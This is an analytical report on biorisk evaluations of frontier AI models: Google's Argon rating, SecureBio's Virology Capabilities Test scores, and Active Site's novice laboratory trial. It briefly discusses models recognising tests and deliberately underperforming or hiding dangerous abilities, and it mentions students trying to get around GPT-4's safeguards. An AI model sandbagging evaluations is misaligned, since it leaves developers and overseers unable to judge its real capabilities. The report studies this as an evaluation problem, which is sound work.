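The word "approaching" is hard to interpret. Google could not rule out that Deep Think had *reached* the CCL, so on a literal reading it is less concerned about Argon, even though Argon is a much stronger model. The change in the CCL's wording might explain this, or Google may have phrased the summary loosely. Google no longer offers the plain assurance that King gave in July, but it does not say in the summary that Argon has reached the CCL.

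According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and the effect on the results is unclear. If a model deliberately did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, its developer could mistake the low score for a lack of ability. Google's report has a section on this possibility for the CBRN tests.

### How much Google publishes

Google now publishes far more than it did in early 2025. That April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". In November it published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, and its report on Argon is 217 pages long. Google says it expanded its reporting because advancing capabilities require "greater transparency and accountability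 to the public".

For Deep Think, Google stated how many cybersecurity challenges the model solved at each level of difficulty, but for biology it gave neither the result that would count as an alert nor the experts' estimates of uplift. This makes the biology rating harder to check. Google had good reason to withhold its attack scenarios, since publishing them could enable misuse. But a range for the estimated uplift would help an attacker very little, and it would let readers see whether "substantial" meant a doubling or a tenfold increase.

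thezvi makes a similar complaint about the Argon report, writing that it often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean. He also accuses Google of choosing whichever older model makes Argon look better, though his clearest example concerns flattery of users, not biology. He considers the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far. His larger worry is that all three increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, which works only if the people judging take safety seriously.

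Outsiders have few ways to check that judgement at Google. frontierrisk points out that version 3.1 provides for outside experts "as needed" without specifying when Google will consult them or what they will see. Version 3.1 also doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when Google's own teams disagree.

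## The Virology Capabilities Test and scores above expert level

The evidence behind different companies' ratings is hard to compare because each company runs its own tests and withholds many of the details. However, Anthropic and Google have both used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. The best models now score almost three times as high on it as virologists answering questions in their own specialities. The test does not measure most of the other factors that determine whether such a model could help a novice make a weapon.

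### How SecureBio built the test

Many biology tests for AI check whether a model can recall facts. SecureBio wanted to know whether a model could help when an experiment goes wrong and a researcher has to interpret an ambiguous result, often an image, and decide what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that this takes tacit knowledge, which people learn more from colleagues and practice than from textbooks.

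Virologists with at least one year of graduate research wrote the questions, drawing on their own laboratory work. They had almost six years' experience on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions, which other experts reviewed and edited without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

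Each question describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The subjects include isolating viruses, growing cells and altering genes. SecureBio chose methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and closely related methods. It left out a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Scientists use all the techniques in the test for ordinary research, so a high score does not mean a model gave dangerous answers.

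### Strict marking and the expert baseline

SecureBio recommends a format for the VCT in which the test-taker sees a list of statements and must select every correct one and no others. This is stricter than a multiple-choice question with four options, which a guesser has a 25% chance of getting right. Ho and Berg point out that the format is also harder for models than choosing a single answer or writing their own.

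Because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly, a gap in accuracy on individual statements can produce a much larger gap in scores. If each question had five statements, a guesser would get about one question in 32 right. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would score about 22%, and someone who did so a little over 90% of the time would score about 61%, nearly three times as high.

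To set the baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the specialities they had named. With internet access, they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given.

The answer to each question is a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio was surprised by how low individual experts scored against it. SecureBio thinks models score higher because they have absorbed scattered advice from papers, online forums and patents, so asking one is somewhat like asking hundreds of specialists.

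A working virologist can also ask other people, but the experts in the baseline worked alone. A group might have scored much higher, as the expert consensus did on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. Open Philanthropy has given SecureBio a grant to compare models with groups of virologists. Until that comparison is available, "above expert level" on the VCT means above the level of specialists working alone.

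### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out. Scores have risen steadily since then:

| Model | Date of release or test | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | By April 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
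| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (pre-release) | November 2026 | About 61% |

The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from a third-party list, TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The others come from SecureBio, with the GPT-5.6 Sol score taken from its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The latest result is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and the report gives the expert baseline as 21.6%, slightly lower than in 2025.

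By spring 2026, the best models had outscored every virologist in the baseline. According to SecureBio, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to do so and GPT-5.5 was the second.

The long-term rise is much larger than any plausible error, but the latest three-point gain is not. If the 322 questions are a sample of the problems a virologist might meet, a score of 61% has a margin of error of about five points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but four pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from about 59% to 62%, a spread about as large as the model's gain over its predecessor. SecureBio found no distinct step change in the new model's biological capabilities.

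### Refusals and the other knowledge tests

A model may refuse a question that it could answer correctly. SecureBio therefore reports refusal-corrected scores, which leave out the questions a model refused. If a model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and answers 36 of the remaining 60 correctly, its raw score is 36% and its refusal-corrected score is 60%. The corrected score is more useful for judging a capability threshold, but it does not measure how much help the public would get.

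The correction for refusals becomes unreliable when a model refuses most of a test, because the questions it answers may be easier than the ones it refuses. On one of SecureBio's other tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. SecureBio marks such results with a warning. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the VCT, so its score of 52.0% needed no correction. Testers can avoid the problem by using a version of the model without safeguards, which OpenAI supplied for GPT-6.2 Astra.

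SecureBio has three other knowledge tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models write their answers, and graders mark them against a list of points that an answer must include or avoid.

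| Test | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | About 54% | About 3 points higher |
| HPCT | 64.7% | – | Slightly higher |
| MBCT | 56.2% | About 60% | Lower |
| WCB | 53.2% | About 68% | Lower |

GPT-5.6 Sol set records on every test in the table except HPCT, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra improved on two tests and did worse on two. A company that reported only the VCT would make Astra look more capable than one that reported only WCB.

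Test conditions can also shift a score by several points. SecureBio describes GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% on WCB as about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 53.2%. To make comparisons fairer, SecureBio now calculates all its scores the same way and publishes them on a dashboard.

### From a high score to a capable novice

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned in 2025 that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". To get from a high VCT score to that conclusion, one has to accept all of the following:

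1. The model scored well because it understands virology.
2. The questions resemble the problems that stop real projects.
3. Good advice on the methods in the test carries over to the more dangerous work that SecureBio left out.
4. A novice can describe a problem well enough to get good advice.
5. The novice can tell good advice from bad.
6. The novice can carry out the advice by hand, with suitable equipment and materials.

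A model can score well without understanding if it saw the answers during training. To prevent this contamination, SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* recommends that test makers keep some questions private and put a distinctive string of text in their files so that developers can find and exclude them from training data. A model may also score well by using shortcuts, such as a tendency for correct statements to be longer or more carefully worded than incorrect ones.

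SecureBio has updated the test, and describes the new version, VCT-v2, as more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If the model had relied heavily on the shortcuts that SecureBio removed, its score should have fallen, unless the new version is easier in other ways. The similar scores therefore suggest that it did not rely heavily on those shortcuts, but they are weaker evidence against contamination, because leaked answers could help a model on both versions if they share material.

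The VCT seems realistic, since SecureBio says it covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* says that when models score in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants, critics dismiss them as repeating what anyone could have found on Google. The VCT avoids this objection because SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching online. This matters for uplift, since a novice without a model would still have the internet.

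But the virologists' scores show that the test captures only part of practical ability. They averaged 22% yet do successful laboratory work, so a VCT score cannot be read as someone's chance of succeeding at an experiment. In a real laboratory, virologists can repeat a failed experiment, ask a colleague or try a different method.

Novices may struggle to use a model's knowledge. In the test, an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and supplied the right image. A beginner may not realise something has gone wrong, or may leave out the detail that matters. SecureBio accepts this objection "to some degree" but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only expert advice will help. This is plausible, especially for someone with a science degree, but the VCT cannot confirm it because no beginners take part.

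The advice will also sometimes be wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra made at least one mistake on nearly four questions in ten. The strict marking exaggerates the problem, since an answer with one wrong statement may still be useful. But a novice is less likely than an expert to notice the mistake, and might lose weeks by following it.

No written test measures the tacit knowledge that people acquire only by working with their hands, which Ho and Berg distinguish from tacit knowledge in general. They also cite virologists who say that creating synthetic viruses requires well-equipped laboratories that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. But virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

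Donoughe, who used to direct SecureBio's AI group, writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how much of their knowledge can't be put into words. The VCT supports this for troubleshooting advice, since models learned from written material what virologists regarded as know-how. It is much weaker evidence about manual skill.

SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that did well on problems like those in the test would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model at work. Only trials with human participants can test whether those gains appear in practice and whether novices benefit too.

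### Epoch AI's critique and SecureBio's reply

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biological evaluations in June 2025. They found that automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they had evaluated their released models.

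They considered the VCT much more informative than the two other tests that companies used most often, LAB-Bench and WMDP. LAB-Bench includes ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in the style of a science quiz and was designed partly to help developers remove such knowledge from models.

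Even on the VCT, Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring but a high score ambiguous, because tests almost always leave out real-world complications. They think that beating experts on such a difficult test makes the danger more credible but does not establish it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly asks policymakers to rely on precise accounts of how AI would increase the risk of harm, and on realistic, properly controlled studies.

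SecureBio agrees that large studies of people working in real laboratories would be stronger evidence, but it defends question-and-answer tests mainly on practical grounds. A new test costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while a large laboratory study costs millions and may be out of date within months. SecureBio compares its tests to the experiments on cells that drug developers run before clinical trials. It also makes the argument behind METR's template policy, that a model which fails a test despite proper elicitation is less likely to pose the corresponding danger.

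Failing a test can change a risk estimate more than passing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model could seriously help novices, and that 95% of models with that ability would pass a certain test, but so would half of the models without it. Failing would lower the chance that the model has the ability to about 4%, while passing would raise it only to about 45%.

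A model's failure on the test is reassuring only if nearly every dangerous model would pass. As SecureBio acknowledges, a dangerous model could fail because testers did not elicit its full ability, or because it recognised the test and hid that ability.

The VCT's difficulty also makes it harder to rule out risk. A virologist who scored 22% could presumably teach a novice a great deal, so a model with the same score might be able to as well. A model's score would be reassuring only if it were well below the expert average, perhaps close to guessing. The leading models already outscored the median expert when SecureBio published the test, so their results could not have ruled out risk. The test can still help rule out risk from much weaker models, such as small ones that people run on their own computers.

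### Testing models that know more than the experts

A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models from one another, usually because they all score close to the highest achievable score. Anthropic described the VCT as saturated in May 2025 because Claude had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg object that this confuses exceeding the expert baseline with saturating the test, since the highest score at the time was only 43.8%. They were right, since scores later rose to 61%. But Anthropic had a practical point, because a test can stop being useful for ruling out a danger long before it is saturated.

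Other biology tests have reached that limit. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found signs of saturation in several, including the biology part of WMDP. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a set of hard tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. An average score across all tasks could hide that progress, because models have no room to improve on the easy ones.

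Nobody knows the highest achievable score on the VCT. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If some of those answers are wrong, a perfect model would score below 100%. Donoughe also points out that experts cannot supply reliable answers once models know more than they do.

One solution, which Donoughe proposes, is to ask models to predict the results of new experiments, since no expert needs to know these in advance. OpenAI has begun to do this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The method doesn't work for new ideas or theories, whose value may take years to become clear.

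SecureBio also hopes to make its tests more informative by linking them to laboratory studies. If a study records where a model's bad advice caused a novice to fail, researchers can check whether newer models make the same mistake on a matching question. With enough of these links, researchers could use a cheap test to estimate how much a new model would help people, instead of running a laboratory study for each release. The estimate would be reliable only for people and tasks similar to those in the original study.

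Harder questions can track models' progress, but they cannot restore evaluators' ability to rule out that a model could help novices. Experts score under 15% on WCB, according to the same post that carries Donoughe's essay, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68%. If the best models failed a harder future test, that might be evidence that they could not help experts develop novel threats. It would be little evidence about known threats, because a model can fail to predict the result of a new experiment and still be able to answer everything a novice would need to ask.

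## The laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, soon after leading models began to outscore virologists on written tests, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether those models could help beginners in a real laboratory. After eight weeks, four of the 77 people who had AI models as well as the internet had completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. It is therefore unlikely that the models of that summer gave beginners a very large benefit, but the trial was too small to rule out a smaller one.

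Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the trial's results on 18 February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They describe the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were small, short, or both.

### The participants and the two groups

Active Site recruited adults in the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. They averaged about 115 on a nonverbal reasoning test with a general average of 100. They received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the study. Most were close to the novice described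 in OpenAI's High threshold, although few had a degree.

An independent statistician divided the participants at random, using a public source of random numbers so that nobody could influence who got the models. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who judged their results did not. Active Site registered its main outcome before the work began and its analysis plan before anyone had compared the groups.

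The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read discussion forums but not post questions, and Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices and network. Four people still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

The other group could also use any leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. At the start these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

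### Harmless substitutes for dangerous work

The tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and an extra task, measuring an amount of RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, because someone who fails at any of them cannot produce a virus this way.

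Active Site told participants what to achieve and left them to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total), but could not study the subject outside those sessions.

All the materials were low-risk, and the tasks were biologically unconnected, so they did not add up to making anything dangerous. Safety officers supervised the work. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the trial, and an advisory board of outside experts considered the risks of publishing it. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. The Forum's members include companies whose models were used in the trial, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over its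 design or conduct.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the steps into one project, and Active Site simplified some tasks, particularly DNA assembly. The completion rates therefore do not measure anyone's chance of making a virus from scratch, let alone a weapon.

### Results task by task

Hong and colleagues report how many people completed the core sequence. The counts below for the individual tasks were calculated as the whole numbers that match their published differences and ratios.

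| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **4 (5.2%)** | **5 (6.6%)** | **0.79** |

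The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur 5.9% of the time, just above the conventional limit of 5%.

The gap in growing cells was clearer among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Of the 64 with models, 51 succeeded, compared with 40 of the 64 without (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models improved performance on this task. They are probably right, but they compared several tasks without adjusting for the greater likelihood of finding a difference by chance. A common adjustment for four comparisons would require a P value below 0.0125.

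The advantage in producing a virus may come largely from greater success at growing cells, which participants had to do before they could attempt it. Of those who grew cells, 26% with models and 21% without went on to produce the virus.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks other than the warm-up into 22 steps. More people in the group with models completed each step, except the last step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who completes an early step is more likely to complete later ones. Still, it suggests that models help beginners get started. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting one combined answer and searching for the pieces. In the trial, people with models made their first request for DNA-assembly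 materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

### What so few completions could detect

When planning the trial, Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. A trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting such a difference. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27% for the two groups, or about 9 and 21 people. All these forecasts were far too high, mainly because assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than pilot tests had suggested.

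Five people in the internet group finished. For the result to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used, 13 people with models would have had to finish, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. If ten had finished, models would have appeared to double a novice's chance of success, but the trial would still have reported no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's chance of detecting effects of various sizes, given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6% on the core tasks. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

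Settling the question this way would require a much larger trial. By a standard calculation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would require about 350 people in each group, and the same chance of detecting a 40% relative increase would require about 1,800. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that when only about 6% succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Differences are easier to detect on tasks that about half of people complete, but each of those tasks covers only part of the work.

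### "No significant difference" and "no uplift"

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759. If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with models having no effect on completing the core tasks, but it doesn't show that they had none.

For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. As a difference, the interval runs from 9.9 percentage points lower to 6.9 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence against the 21.6-point gain that Active Site had planned for, but not against a five-point gain, which would nearly double the baseline success rate.

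To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in a Bayesian model. Only nine people had completed the core sequence, but participants had completed 279 individual tasks in total. The model treated the effects on different tasks as related and allowed for differences in participants' ability. The researchers estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of a positive effect is 85.5%.

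The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence. The earlier interval comes directly from the four and five completions, while this one is a prediction for a new task. For the core sequence, the Bayesian estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. But three other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar overall estimates. The AI models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, though anything from slight harm to somewhat more than a doubling remains plausible.

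That range makes an average uplift of fivefold very unlikely for the models in this trial. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found an uplift that large.

The range is also relevant to two ratings from 2025, because participants could use both o3, which OpenAI rated below High, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3. The trial gives some support to OpenAI's rating. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to apply ASL-3 when it was unsure, since neither company had set a numerical threshold.

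The interval describes the average effect on this kind of participant under these conditions, so it is weak evidence of the effect on an unusually able or determined person. Anthropic's policy assumed attackers had up to a year, while the trial allowed 156 hours. Many participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a model can often diagnose a problem better from a picture. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

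### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Models that beat virologists at troubleshooting questions gave beginners little measurable help with the core laboratory tasks. On computer-based tasks, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The gap may exist because the novices lacked tacit knowledge or because the models gave bad advice. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting, because better models should give better advice but may do much less to improve a person's manual skill.

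The argument that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge predates the trial. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, neither of which a model can pass on in text. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, says in the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* that people wrongly infer from the sale of equipment for legitimate uses that biological weapons are easy to make. She bases her view on an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes. Living organisms are sensitive to handling, and even well-funded state programmes rarely achieved what they had planned. This is strong evidence about large-scale weapons production, but those programmes had no online video or AI.

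The trial's results support this side. People with models could get expert-level advice every day, but no more of them assembled the DNA than people in the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

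On the other side, Brent and McKelvey, in a 2025 paper published by RAND, consider the tacit-knowledge barrier overrated, citing the Norwegian bomb-maker. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already eroded parts of it. RAND researcher Steph Guerra is concerned that AI will let more people gain the expertise needed to create dangerous viruses (RAND, 2026 interview), but this is a forecast, not a finding about novices.

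Some of the best evidence for this side comes from the internet group. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 42 of 76 novices grew cells with only the internet, and five completed all three core tasks without a teacher or an AI model. Hong and colleagues call the success rate for growing cells much higher than anticipated, although at 55% it was close to the 53% they had used to plan the trial. The popularity of YouTube also suggests that people can learn some practical skills without a mentor in the room.

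A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models offers more direct evidence about why they failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports the analysis, which concentrated on the DNA task. That task began with choices that a person could make entirely on a computer.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for this task. According to the notebooks, 27 of them used the wrong materials in their final attempt and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of 41% at the practical stage. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which would put the rate at 21% and suggest that most had failed at the bench. But many of those 56 had requested several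 options that merely included the right ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice and responded badly to poorly written questions. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes. These findings weaken the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge was the main barrier, since about half of the people who requested materials for the DNA task had already made mistakes before manual skill could help them.

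However, 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly still failed, so the practical barrier remains. If a better model had led all 60 people to the right choices and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the whole group and 1.75 times the internet group's rate, a substantial increase from the ratio of 0.85 in the trial. This is a generous estimate of the effect of correcting the advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

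Both sides may therefore be partly right. A lack of tacit knowledge limits what a novice can do even with good advice, but the trial cannot show by how much, because many participants did not have good advice. A trial with more accurate models would separate the two explanations better. If novices chose correctly and still failed just as often, the case for tacit knowledge would be much stronger.

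### Results that arrive after the next release

The models in the trial were out of date by the time it was published, since Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the study. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. This trial ran for eight weeks, and a team of four needed more than a year to prepare and carry it out.

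No published trial appears to have tested models from 2026 on novices in a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still refer to such studies as future work. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial. Until someone does, developers have to rely on written tests, computer-based studies and a result from the summer of 2025 to judge how much current models help in the laboratory.

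An old trial is still useful as a baseline. Righetti notes that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI, and that the trial measured it. If a later trial with similar participants and tasks found a gain of 15 percentage points, this baseline would make the gain much easier to interpret. Several people also lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the result. That was reasonable for the models of mid-2025, but the result is less reassuring about later models, particularly if they no longer make the mistakes that held participants back.

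Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, instead of asking companies to run one for every release. Researchers could then check whether cheaper tests still predict what people do in a laboratory. The 153-novice trial cost $1.9 million, while LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the VCT an estimated $0.4 million. He considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, a bigger obstacle than money. Adding another model costs little once participants are in place, but comparing models with each other would need more people, since this trial was already too small to measure the effect of all of them together.

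Waiting for the next trial also means accepting some risk. Righetti argues that the risk may be tolerable for a model that its developer controls, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a trial finds a problem. He therefore wants companies to build and test those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. His proposal doesn't work for models with published weights, such as gpt-oss.

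## Trials of planning and computer-based biology tasks

Trials in which people write answers or plans are easier to run than laboratory trials, and three large ones have reached different conclusions about how much AI helps with biology. OpenAI reported in January 2024 that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Two years later, researchers at the data company Scale AI, the non-profit SecureBio and two universities reported that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In July 2026, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights found no material uplift in biology from an unnamed frontier model. The teams tested different models on different people, but much of the disagreement comes from their choices of baseline, outcome and cut-off.

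### GPT-4 and "mild uplift"

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared six weeks after the company's first Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model made information about biological threats easier to obtain. It recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

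Each participant completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks concerned different agents, so the answers together did not describe how to make any one weapon. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the accuracy, completeness and innovation of each answer from 1 to 10. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found the tasks.

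With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students, though this may partly reflect the length of model-written answers. GPT-4 had no clear effect on the other three measures.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so if OpenAI counted all 50, a P value had to be below 0.001 to be significant. By a standard calculation, a trial with 25 people on each side would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 without the correction. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had examined only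 that measure.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, although in principle only a 10 meant success. On almost every task, more people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not significant. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results. At a cut-off of 9 or 10, too few people qualified on four of the five tasks for a useful comparison. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know how large an increase would be dangerous.

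The experts' larger gain does not show that GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because the two groups used different versions. The experts had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model without safeguards could help novices, which the trial did not test. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had expected.

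"Mild" fairly describes the average gains, but "at most" is too strong, because the trial could detect only very large effects and could have missed a moderate one. OpenAI also found in the trial that dangerous information was easier to obtain online than it had realised, and concluded that lack of access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to hold attackers back.

### Novices who outscored experts

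Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026). They tested 57 people on tasks that needed only a computer. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47 could program and had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each typically completed one longer task, with or without models.

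Participants with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These three were also available in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, though Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through and only 11% of participants used it. The questions came from eight tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and SecureBio's three other knowledge tests. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours for the longest exercise.

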